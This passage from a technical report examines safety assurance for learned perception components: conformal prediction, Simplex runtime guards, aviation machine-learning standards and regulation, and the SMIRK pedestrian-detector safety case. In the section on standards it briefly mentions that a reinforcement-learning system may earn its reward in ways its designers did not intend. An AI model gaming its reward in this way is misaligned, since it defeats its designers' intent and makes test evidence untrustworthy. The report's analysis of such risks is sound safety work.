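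P(Ŷ − q ≤ Y ≤ Ŷ + q) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 calibration images and α = 5 per cent, q is the 95th smallest error. If q is 2.4 metres and the network places the aircraft 1 metre right of the centreline, the range runs from 1.4 metres left to 3.4 metres right.

The proof assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration images and the new one is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds however opaque or inaccurate the network is, but an inaccurate network produces wide ranges, which can cause needless stops. With a position error of 2.4 metres, the monitor in the earlier example would have to stop an aircraft moving at 10 metres per second even if it were on the centreline.

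Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If the calibration images come from midday and the aircraft taxis at dawn, the new errors will tend to be larger than most of the calibration errors, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even when it does hold, it is an average over all images. If one image in ten came from dawn, the range could contain the true position in 99 per cent of daytime images but only 59 per cent of dawn images and still reach 95 per cent overall. Very low failure rates also require a lot of data. For α = 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 calibration images to give a finite range.

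*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies the method to a simulated version of the taxiing task. The network sorts each image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading, and conformal prediction turns its output into a set of possible combinations. The shield then permits only actions that are safe for every combination in the set. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain estimate. However, the training and calibration images came from the same simulated collection, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to a real airport, where the images would differ from the simulator's.

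Conformal methods can also detect anomalies. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists airport images, self-driving data and an underwater vehicle among the test cases. The detector gives each image a strangeness score and compares it with the calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration images at least as strange) / (n + 1)

If the detector raises an alarm whenever p is at most 5 per cent, exchangeable images will trigger it no more than 5 per cent of the time. This limits false alarms on familiar images but does not guarantee a minimum detection rate for unfamiliar ones, which is the figure a safety assessor would want.

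### Synergistic Simplex and the cost of caution

False alarms matter because a guard that keeps stopping the vehicle may be safe but useless. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tackle this problem for cars. Their starting point is an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar program looks for obstacles that the learned system has missed and brakes if it finds one. The program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

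y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program. Because small obstacles can be detected only at short range, the formula also gives a maximum speed at which the car can stop in time.

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for an obstacle beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex lets the guard use the learned system's lane detection. The guard then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but releases the throttle without braking for one in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA driving simulator by making the learned system miss a parked obstacle, with 10 runs for each combination.

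| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed past an obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both guards stopped the car, and it did not finish the route with either one. In a separate simulator, the guard sent the obstacle's location to a planner, which could then change lanes before the car needed an emergency stop. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both improvements in one driving system.

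Bansal and colleagues prove that using lane detection preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles. The proof assumes that lane detection and the sensors work and that obstacles stand still. They note that an obstacle moving away from the car is also safe, which covers some motorway driving. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

The proof also requires lane detection and obstacle detection to be independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. Their errors could still be correlated. In the tested system, one learned driving model produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so fog or an odd road layout could make both wrong at once.

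If lane and obstacle detection both fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault reaches the car's planner, f₂ the same chance for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault disables the guard. The probability that a fault reaches the planner is f₁ for Perception Simplex, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex, and f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no guard. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, these probabilities are 20, 56 and 92 per cent. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that depends on f₃ being small and on double failures being rare.

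### Should safety rest on the guard?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue for guards in general, drawing on their experience with critical systems. Engineers seldom understand a learned component well enough to show that it behaves correctly in every circumstance. If they can assure it only weakly, another part of the system has to compensate, such as a guard whose checks they can assure strongly. Bloomfield and Rushby are scathing about relying on further training of the model instead, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

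Protection systems in nuclear plants, for example, keep pressure, temperature and similar quantities within set limits without using a detailed model of the reactor core. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a safe operating region a viability domain. Engineers can often define one even when they can't model everything that happens inside it.

If a network steers towards the edge once in 100 trips and the guard fails in one of every 100,000 such cases, the aircraft leaves the taxiway once in 10 million trips. The network's error rate can therefore be mediocre, but the guard's failure rate has to be measured in the cases where the network fails, because the same conditions may cause both to fail.

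One objection to guarding a perception network is that the guard needs perception of its own. In the presentation, Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. The safety nets for collision avoidance did not have this problem because they stored mistakes that developers had already found, but a camera guard has to deal with images nobody has checked. If it needs a second neural network to find pedestrians, the developers have to assure that network too.

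One answer is to use different sensors. The Collins guard can measure the aircraft's position by GPS because the taxiway doesn't move and its location is in a database. Goodloe notes that engineers who can't specify a learned component can sometimes specify safe operation in terms of other parts of the system. This works well for TaxiNet, but a driverless car can't look up the positions of pedestrians in a database. Driverless cars add lidar and radar to their cameras, which helps only to the extent that the sensors fail in different conditions.

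Engineers can also give the monitor a simpler task. The lidar program in Perception Simplex only has to detect that something is in the way, without identifying it. This is much easier to verify, but the car must then brake for an empty cardboard box as it would for a child. Engineers can simplify the task further by narrowing the operational design domain, for instance by limiting speed or keeping the vehicle away from crossing traffic, but each restriction makes the vehicle less useful as it strengthens the proof.

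The case for guards is therefore strongest when safety depends on position, speed and solid obstacles, and much weaker when it depends on recognising what something is or predicting what it will do. For example, geometry alone isn't enough to predict whether a person at the kerb is about to cross.

Even a fully verified guard can enforce the wrong rule. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures in modern aircraft accidents to the system's requirements, and attribute none of the accidents to a failure to verify the system against those requirements. The logic that kept the Lufthansa A320 from using its thrust reversers at Warsaw was a guard of this kind, and it met its specification.

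### Standards and approvals

The standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard for run-time assurance of unmanned aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It covers aircraft with a complex function, such as a neural network, and describes how monitors should detect unsafe behaviour and switch to a recovery function. The larger goal, as Cofer explained in 2020, was for the FAA to accept monitors built to the standard, which would let a manufacturer keep improving the complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified.

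*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a study for the US Air Force, analyses the hazards of the same architecture, a neural-network controller with run-time assurance. The analysis is useful preparation for a safety case, but it does not authorise flight.

Nuclear operators have long relied on protection systems around conventional equipment, but learned components in civil aviation have no comparable service record. The lack of certifications that AOPA reported in October 2025 also applies to networks with guards.

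## Aviation's machine-learning standard and rules: what was adopted and what was left out

The ASTM standard covers the monitors around a learned component. Aviation still has no published standard for the component itself, although the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. If regulators recognise it as a means of compliance, applicants won't have to negotiate the evidence for each product separately, the way Collins did for its cruise-level network.

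### The machine-learning constituent

The draft applies to a "machine-learning constituent", which SAE International and EUROCAE define as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run, treated as a single unit for assurance. In Daedalean's landing aid, the constituent would presumably include both networks and the code that crops the image for the second one, but not the conventional software that looks up the runway's width.

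The boundary matters because a good network gives wrong answers if the program feeding it prepares images differently from the program used in training, and tests of the network alone would miss this. Engineers follow the existing rules for aircraft systems and safety assessment above the constituent. Below it, they follow DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware, neither of which the draft changes.

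The development cycle in between, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, resembles EASA's W-shaped process. Developers define the constituent's requirements and architecture, manage the data, train and verify the model, and implement it for the aircraft. Testing each piece of software or hardware separately can't show that the model still performs as it did after training, so developers have to assess it again after integration.

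A functional hazard assessment sets the assurance level, and a more serious failure brings more demanding objectives and more documents to produce. The committee equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, with some error accepted. It also considers a deployed model either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These positions are consistent if "correct" means "within the error limit". A sign detector that must find 95 per cent of signs is correct even if it misses 4 per cent. This gives learned components a workable legal status, but it makes the choice of threshold very important, and the runway-sign team chose its 95 per cent arbitrarily.

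### Why the draft excludes online and reinforcement learning

The first issue covers only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the model on labelled examples before it enters service and don't change its weights afterwards. The draft applies only up to DAL C and the air-traffic equivalents, AL 3 and SWAL 2, so developers can't use it if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. It also excludes information security and human factors.

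Online learning, in which a model keeps training during operation, would undermine the test evidence because a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. If a landing aid adjusted its weights after every approach, the network used on the tenth approach would be untested, and each aircraft could end up with a different network. Manufacturers can still retrain a model on the ground, but they need evidence for the new version.

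The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue of the standard. In this method, a program learns by trial and error from a reward, such as points for staying on the taxiway centreline. Its own actions determine which situations it meets, so reviewers have no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect. It may also earn the reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

This exclusion is based on the training method, not the task. The ACAS Xu networks choose a sequence of actions, but they were trained on a table of correct answers, so they would probably count as supervised learning. The DAL C limit would be the obstacle for them.

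### Seven years of drafting

The committee has published two documents since 2019, the Statement of Concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in December 2024. SAE International says the taxonomy is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations.

SAE International's first ballot on the standard closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That number shows wide interest, but not how many comments were serious objections. From 1 August to mid-September, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from anyone who registered. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

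ED-324 missed its June target, which EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* had already moved to the third quarter of 2026. In October 2026, the committee's web page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The worked use cases, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, were due in June 2027, along with a gap analysis for reinforcement learning. If both dates hold, the standard's first users will have to apply it for about six months without the committee's examples.

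### EASA's concept papers and proposed rules

EASA began with guidance, publishing a first concept paper in December 2021 that covered Level 1 AI, which assists people. Issue 02, in March 2024, added Level 2, in which AI cooperates with people and may act under their oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels depend on the human's role, while the rigour required by a DAL depends on the possible harm. A landing aid that only advises the pilot could therefore be Level 1 and still need DAL C.

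EASA presents Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance. EASA may still apply the objectives to a real project by turning them into special conditions for one applicant, and according to its AI roadmap, it was already doing this with the first two concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's summary of its AI work for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product (EASA, 2026).

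The formal rules began with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. In it, EASA proposes its own detailed specifications for meeting the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems in aviation. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. It is generic, so a second proposal has to adapt it to fields such as airworthiness and air traffic control. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend.

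Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them and that the second proposal was still to come. The first proposal refers to ED-324, a standard that is still a draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern about ED-324 was whether it would be ready in time.

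On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules or knowledge) and Level 3 operations, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation ended on 12 August, and EASA still called the document "proposed" in September. The terms of reference base the rulemaking on Issue 02, so Issue 03 doesn't bring reinforcement learning into the rules.

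By October 2026, neither the standard nor the European rules had been adopted. Applicants had guidance, which EASA could make binding for individual projects.

### The FAA starts from applications

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA asks applicants to use existing certification processes unless those are clearly inadequate, and to settle the remaining questions in Issue Papers. It hopes to learn from individual products which evidence works, and to standardise later. In a March 2024 briefing, the FAA (2024) had identified one gap in those processes: traditional software assurance doesn't cover the requirements and reviews that training and test datasets need.

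Both regulators want to start with fixed models and low-risk functions, but they disagree about how much weight to give the development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that ED-324 puts more emphasis on how developers build a model than on how the model performs once deployed. The FAA prefers to judge the finished model by measured characteristics such as its expected error.

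The FAA has a point, since a developer could complete every step of a process and still produce a mediocre network. But the strength of a test result as evidence also depends on the process behind it. If two teams each report a 1 per cent error rate, but one tested its network on video frames from the training flights, that team's result is much weaker evidence. A reader could discover this only from the record of how the teams handled their data.

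An applicant who wants to sell in both markets may have to satisfy both regulators. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated work could make learned components uneconomic. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which would save money with a common process, but the concern is reasonable.

### Evidence for data quality and generalisation

EASA's concept papers require developers to define data quality, including completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, and to check the datasets against those definitions. An applicant could submit the following today:

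- a list of the conditions in the ODD, with the number of images for each, like the runway-sign team's tags for snow and afternoon light
- a record of where each image came from and which model versions used it
- the results of an independent check on a random sample of labels
- evidence that nobody used the test images in development

If an inspector finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen labels, the error rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In a collection of 200,000 images, up to about 2,000 labels could still be wrong. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent requires checking 3,000 labels without finding a mistake. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 17 hours, which is a small amount of work for an aircraft project. Checking labels doesn't show that the images are representative, which is much harder to establish.

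The concept papers also call for quantifiable generalisation bounds, meaning limits on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on its training data. For a neural network that processes camera images, the most convincing submission would be a result from an independent test set, with errors broken down by runway, light and weather. The statistical margin would be calculated from the number of separate approaches, not the number of video frames.

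Such a result is rarely enough on its own. At DAL C, if an aircraft made one approach per hour and every wrong estimate caused a failure, demonstrating the allowed failure rate would take about 300,000 independent approaches without an error. An applicant therefore also has to show how the rest of the system catches or tolerates the network's mistakes.

No regulator has published a pass mark for either objective. After the MLEAP project, EASA's September 2026 summary still offered authorities questions to ask, such as how the applicant selected and labelled the data. Those questions are sensible, but an applicant can't tell from them how many images of snow, for example, are enough.

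### Explainability for developers and pilots

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers, assessors and accident investigators need a different kind of explanation from the kind pilots and air traffic controllers need.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list several methods that can help a developer understand why a network made a mistake and whether it gets its right answers for good reasons. These include simpler model designs, rules extracted from a network, and heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. If these don't give enough insight, EASA expects additional safety measures.

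One way to make a heatmap is to blur each part of an image in turn and measure the change:

importance of a region = output for the original image − output with that region blurred

A heatmap made by blurring one region of an image at a time can miss a serious fault. Suppose a network's confidence that an image contains a runway is y = max(r, h), where r comes from the runway markings and h from a row of hangars beside them, and both equal 0.9. Blurring either region alone leaves y at 0.9 because the other is still visible. Each region therefore gets an importance of zero, and the heatmap is blank. But the network would report a runway wherever similar hangars appeared. Blurring both regions together would reveal the dependence, but only if the developer thought of trying that pair.

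The aviation studies offer limited evidence that such methods reveal faults. Balduzzi and colleagues used blurring and found a clue that the landing network relied on the scenery around one runway, but its large errors on runways held back from training had already shown this weakness more directly. Fremont and colleagues changed conditions in the simulator, without looking inside TaxiNet, and found that the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors.

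Of the three studies, Păsăreanu and colleagues' comes closest to measuring a detection rate. Their extracted rules rejected 26 per cent of the images in which TaxiNet mistook a position near the edge for a central one. But the rules rejected 18 per cent of all images, so they caught these dangerous errors only slightly more often than rejecting the same number of images at random would have. This result covers one set of rules for one prototype, so it doesn't show how well explanation methods work in general. None of the three studies planted known faults in a network and counted how many an explanation method found, which is the figure an assessor would need.

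Explanations are better evidence about the cause of a known fault than about the absence of unknown faults. A developer could submit a record of each serious test failure that includes the suspected cause, an experiment that changed only that cause, and the result after correction. A reviewer may find a heatmap convincing just because it highlights the runway, so a collection of plausible heatmaps would be much weaker evidence.

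Pilots, by contrast, have to decide whether to follow advice, often within seconds. An aircraft flying at 70 knots covers 180 metres in five seconds, so a pilot on final approach has no time to study a heatmap. A short warning that the runway is outside the system's operating conditions would be more useful. A pilot given advice on cruise level has more time and might want to know which wind forecast and aircraft weight the advice assumes.

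A confidence display might help, but developers have to test it as carefully as the advice itself. The landing network badly understated its uncertainty on unfamiliar runways, so a pilot who relied on that estimate would have trusted the network too much where it was least reliable. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

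Applicants could address this with simulator trials that include some wrong advice. They would measure how often pilots reject it, how often they reject good advice, and how long they take, with and without the explanation. The first issue of ED-324 leaves out human factors, so it won't include guidance on running such trials. EUROCAE planned a separate report on human factors for the end of 2026.

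### Why a larger system earns no discount

EASA does not assign a network a lower assurance level just because it is one part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's restrictions to limited operational experience with machine learning and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

The policy makes sense because other software around a network doesn't necessarily catch its mistakes. Suppose a network gives dangerously wrong guidance once in 1,000 approaches, and a conventional check catches 99 per cent of bad estimates. If the check is equally good in all conditions, wrong guidance gets through once in 100,000 approaches. But if the network fails mainly in glare, and the check uses the same camera and catches only half of the errors in glare, wrong guidance gets through about once in 2,000 approaches. An applicant who used the check's average performance over all conditions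 would underestimate the rate of undetected errors by a factor of 50.

The British military regulator, the MAA (2025), also recommends fixed models and suggests supervised learning, but it is more encouraging about architecture, noting that system design can reduce the criticality of the AI element. The two positions are compatible if a lower level requires evidence of independence. The runway-sign team's two networks and monitor might then be accepted, but only after the team measured how often both networks fail together.

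### The case for and against the DAL C ceiling

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the standard does not cover DAL A or B because the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for those levels. EASA has separately said that it will at first accept only applications whose learned constituents contain no DAL A or B items.

The best argument for a ceiling on the assurance level of machine-learning components is that nobody has found a substitute for the evidence aviation uses at the highest levels. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could accumulate 300,000 hours in one year, enough to support a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours if none occurred. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take the same fleet 10,000 years. Flight hours can't demonstrate that rate for conventional software either, but its developers can trace requirements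 into code and check which parts of the code their tests exercise. Developers can't do either for neural networks that process camera images, and a performance threshold can't replace that evidence at DAL A if nobody can measure whether a network meets it.

But these problems start below DAL B, since structural coverage is already uninformative for neural networks at DAL C. The ceiling limits the harm from weak evidence, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence at DAL C.

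The standard's limit on harm varies by aircraft. According to EUROCAE's annual report, a catastrophic failure condition calls for DAL A in a large airliner but may require only DAL C in many small general aviation aircraft. Unless a regulator adds its own restriction, the standard could therefore cover a learned component whose failure might kill everyone aboard a light aircraft.

The ceiling may also exclude systems that would save lives. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications could improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't. One example might be a system that lands the aircraft automatically when the pilot loses consciousness, even if its failure rate would be unacceptable in normal service. But the benefit would depend on the system operating only in emergencies, so developers would have to show that it could not engage by mistake.

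The most persuasive objection is that the ceiling applies regardless of the kind of evidence available. The draft excludes both collision-avoidance and camera networks above DAL C, although a safety net can correct a collision-avoidance network wherever its output differs from its lookup table, and camera networks have no equivalent check. The ceiling is justified for camera networks, but the committee could allow higher levels for small networks with a complete set of correct answers if developers also prove that the system is safe between the grid points and that the aircraft's processor gives the same results.

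## Pedestrian detection in cars: safety arguments and the strength of their evidence

Automotive standards require a safety case for a system such as automatic emergency braking, but each developer decides how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Outsiders can seldom compare such an argument with the data behind it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The Swedish team of researchers and engineers also released the code, images and test reports, so outsiders can compare the argument with the data.

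### Errors that are not faults

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions such as software bugs and broken hardware. A pedestrian detector can miss someone without any malfunction, because the trained network is poor at recognising people in dark coats at dusk. A second standard, ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers such hazards.

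Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain how SOTIF treats a missed pedestrian. The system has a latent insufficiency, and a triggering condition on the road exposes it. The insufficiency may be in the specification, for example if it omits wheelchair users, or in the performance, if the specification includes them but the network recognises them badly. Developers test known triggering conditions and search for others. They then modify the system until the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria that they have to define, such as an accident rate.

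Burton and Herd write the ideal as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A safety contract requires the model's output to satisfy a guarantee, such as locating an obstacle to within 20 centimetres, whenever the input meets the assumptions about the operational design domain and the rest of the car. No camera-based model does this for every input, so developers have to show that the contract holds often enough, weighting each input by how frequently it occurs on the road. They can test only a sample, and nobody knows the true frequencies. Burton and Herd call the possible difference between the estimated and actual failure rates an "assurance gap", which developers have to close with a mixture of statistics and qualitative argument.

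According to Burton and Herd, SOTIF also forms the basis of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that was still a draft when they wrote. The car industry has therefore accepted that a trained model will still make some errors, and that developers have to find and limit them. Neither the contract nor the acceptance criteria give a number for a particular detector.

### One pedestrian on an empty road

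SMIRK's task is about as easy as pedestrian detection can be. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose these conditions so that they could produce a complete safety case.

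The system works in steps:

1. A radar reports an object that the car will hit within four seconds if neither changes course. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in that time.
2. A neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, a small version of the object detector YOLO, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the part of the image around the pedestrian and then reconstructs it. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, the system treats the image as out-of-distribution and rejects it.
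4. A set of rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection survives these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The team identified two hazards. The first is missing a pedestrian, which is very severe, although the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking", or braking for something that isn't a pedestrian, which can also be fatal and leaves the driver no chance to react. The autoencoder is meant to prevent ghost braking.

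All the training and test images came from the simulator. Its catalogue had eight suitable figures: three women and three men in casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. Each figure walked 616 routes across or along the road, at different speeds, angles and distances. The team also recorded 100 scenarios in which a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossed the road, to represent objects for which the car should not brake.

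The developers trained the detector on two of the men and one of the women. They kept the third woman, the boy and the construction worker for the final verification, which engineers from another company led. Testing on figures not used in training is harder than testing on random video frames, which made Daedalean's landing network look better than it was. But the 208,884 verification images contain only three people.

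### What AMLAS asks for

SMIRK's developers built the safety argument with AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages. At each stage, developers fill in a template that connects a claim to its evidence. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each is supported by a document or test result.

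| Stage | Claim | Evidence in general | Evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets its safety requirements in a stated environment | Hazard analysis, descriptions of the system and ODD | A hazard workshop with all partners |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model capture the intent of the safety requirements | Expert review or simulation | A formal inspection by automotive engineers |
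| 3. Data | The data are sufficient for training and testing | Checks that data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Code reviews, automated checks, a sample inspected by hand |
| 4. Learning | The developers trained a suitable model in a suitable way | Development log, internal tests | Results on 139,526 images of two other figures and two shapes |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Independent tests, formal proofs where possible | Results on the 208,884 verification images |
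| 6. Deployment | The model still meets its requirements inside the whole system | Integration tests, recorded assumptions, monitoring in use | Simulated encounters with the complete braking system |

The second step is usually the difficult one. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a stop-sign detector, which must find a sign in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 per cent of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They turn these into one requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which is a standard score that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. A developer then has to show that every model scoring at least 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements, which is hard because strong results on one can offset weak results on another.

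AMLAS requires a justification for such a threshold but doesn't set its value. SMIRK's developers took their main threshold, 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and then checked that it was feasible for their system. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) consider this a general weakness, because it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement or how to choose a suitable target.

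Outside research, AMLAS has spread mainly through guidance. Paterson and colleagues, who include its developers, report that it has supported guidance from Britain's defence laboratory and the English National Health Service, as well as ISO/PAS 8800. They also describe its use on a decision-support tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that is already in clinical use. Deployment revealed that the tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard its designers had missed. The team had to reopen its hazard analysis, a step built into the method. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, and a 2025 extension, AMLAS-RL, adapts it to reinforcement learning.

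### SMIRK's test results

The table compares the results on the verification images with the requirements as Borg and colleagues wrote them.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
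| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images, including some without a pedestrian. In images that show a pedestrian, the detector alone found 99.9 per cent of those within 80 metres. But it produced too many false detections, so SMIRK also needed the autoencoder, which rejected all the geometric shapes.

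The independent verification concluded that the complete component met all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement is that in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the detector must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. This allows 1 per cent of sequences to fail, but 2.3 per cent did. In their results, Borg and colleagues compare the 2.3 per cent with a limit of 3 per cent. One of the two limits may be a mistake, but the safety case needs to specify which one applies, because the component passes only under the 3 per cent limit.

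This requirement also matters more than the simple miss rate, because a car that misses a pedestrian in one image may still detect them in the next, a tenth of a second later. If misses were independent, the overall miss rate within 80 metres would produce two or more misses in about 0.4 per cent of sequences. The measured share is about six times as high, so misses tend to cluster.

The team then tested the whole braking system in 25 encounters with pedestrians, selected from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the pedestrian started only 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before hitting them. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second.

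A short starting distance may not fully explain the second collision. A car that brakes hard loses 0.01 metres per second in about a thousandth of a second, so the brakes can have had almost no effect before the impact. Yet the reported delay between the radar's first warning and the braking command was zero. Either the radar warned very late or the simulated brakes were slow to act. The reported delay can't reveal either problem, because it covers only the time between the warning and the command.

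SMIRK also passed its 13 tests with geometric shapes, and it passed again when all the tests were repeated with small random changes. It technically met its top-level safety requirement even in the two collisions, because that requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, not to avoid the collision.

### The missing construction worker

However, the autoencoder also led to 2,762 additional missed pedestrians on the verification images, all within 50 metres of the car. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of these. For the woman, the number of misses rose only from 74 to 87.

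The autoencoder was trained on images of two men and a woman in ordinary clothes. It was designed to reject people who looked different from them, which is probably why it rejected the construction worker. But he is a pedestrian, and construction workers often work in the road.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of his miss rate. All three figures walked the same routes, so he should appear in about a third of the 87,012 images of pedestrians within 50 metres, or roughly 29,000. The 2,546 extra misses alone then give a miss rate of almost 9 per cent, which is above the 7 per cent limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it. In the complete system, an object stays rejected once the autoencoder has rejected it, so a single mistake could cancel the braking for a whole encounter.

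Borg and colleagues examined groups of pedestrians separately. They treated children as the most troublesome group and showed that the detector still met its limits for them, missing 0.81 per cent within 50 metres. The team also chose proportions of men, women and children for its data similar to those among pedestrians killed in Sweden, with extra women to reduce possible bias. These checks divided people by age and sex, but the dangerous difference was probably clothing, which the requirements cover only with a general statement that the detector must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

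A developer could fix this fault by adding workers to the training images and testing with a worker whom neither network has seen. The weakness in the argument is harder to fix, because the argument had a requirement for appearance, a test for men and a result within the limit, all in the right place in the diagram.

### Do simulated results carry over to the road?

Borg and colleagues never tested SMIRK on real images or in a real car, and they insist that nobody should use it in one. They believe its requirements would carry over to real vehicles, but expect the data and deployment stages to change the most. This is a large exception, because those stages contain much of the evidence that depends on the real world.

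The study itself gives some reason for doubt. SMIRK missed 0.31 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres on the internal test, which used two new pedestrian figures, and 3.2 per cent on the verification images, which used three others. The road, light, camera and software were the same in both, so changing the pedestrians was enough to raise the miss rate tenfold, and on a real road the other conditions would change too.

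The simulator also makes ghost braking look like a smaller problem than it is. Its scenes contain only what someone has scripted, and little varies apart from moving clouds. The tests never required SMIRK to distinguish a pedestrian from a deer, a signpost or a bin bag. The developers gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all geometric shapes a simpler one, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Developers following SOTIF are meant to look for unknown triggering conditions, but they will find few in scenes they scripted themselves.

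Daedalean's landing network performed much worse on unfamiliar runways, even though it was trained mostly on real images. If real images of one runway prepare a network poorly for another, developers need strong evidence before replacing real road images with simulated ones.

Simulation is much better at exposing faults, such as TaxiNet's trouble with shadows, than at ruling them out. Simulators also let engineers test the complete system while it moves, and Borg and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests of the model alone missed many safety violations. Engineers can check the situation that led to a simulated collision on a test track, but they can't work out a collision rate for real roads from 23 avoided collisions.

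To use simulation as evidence of safety, a developer would have to repeat a sample of the simulated encounters on a track, with a dummy as the pedestrian, and compare when the real and simulated cars detect the pedestrian and where they stop. Close agreement would support using the simulator for similar encounters. Developers also need observations of traffic to show that the scripted encounters represent those on the road. Companies that already operate vehicles, such as Waymo, can include such observations in their safety cases.

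### How much to trust a recall of 99.5 per cent

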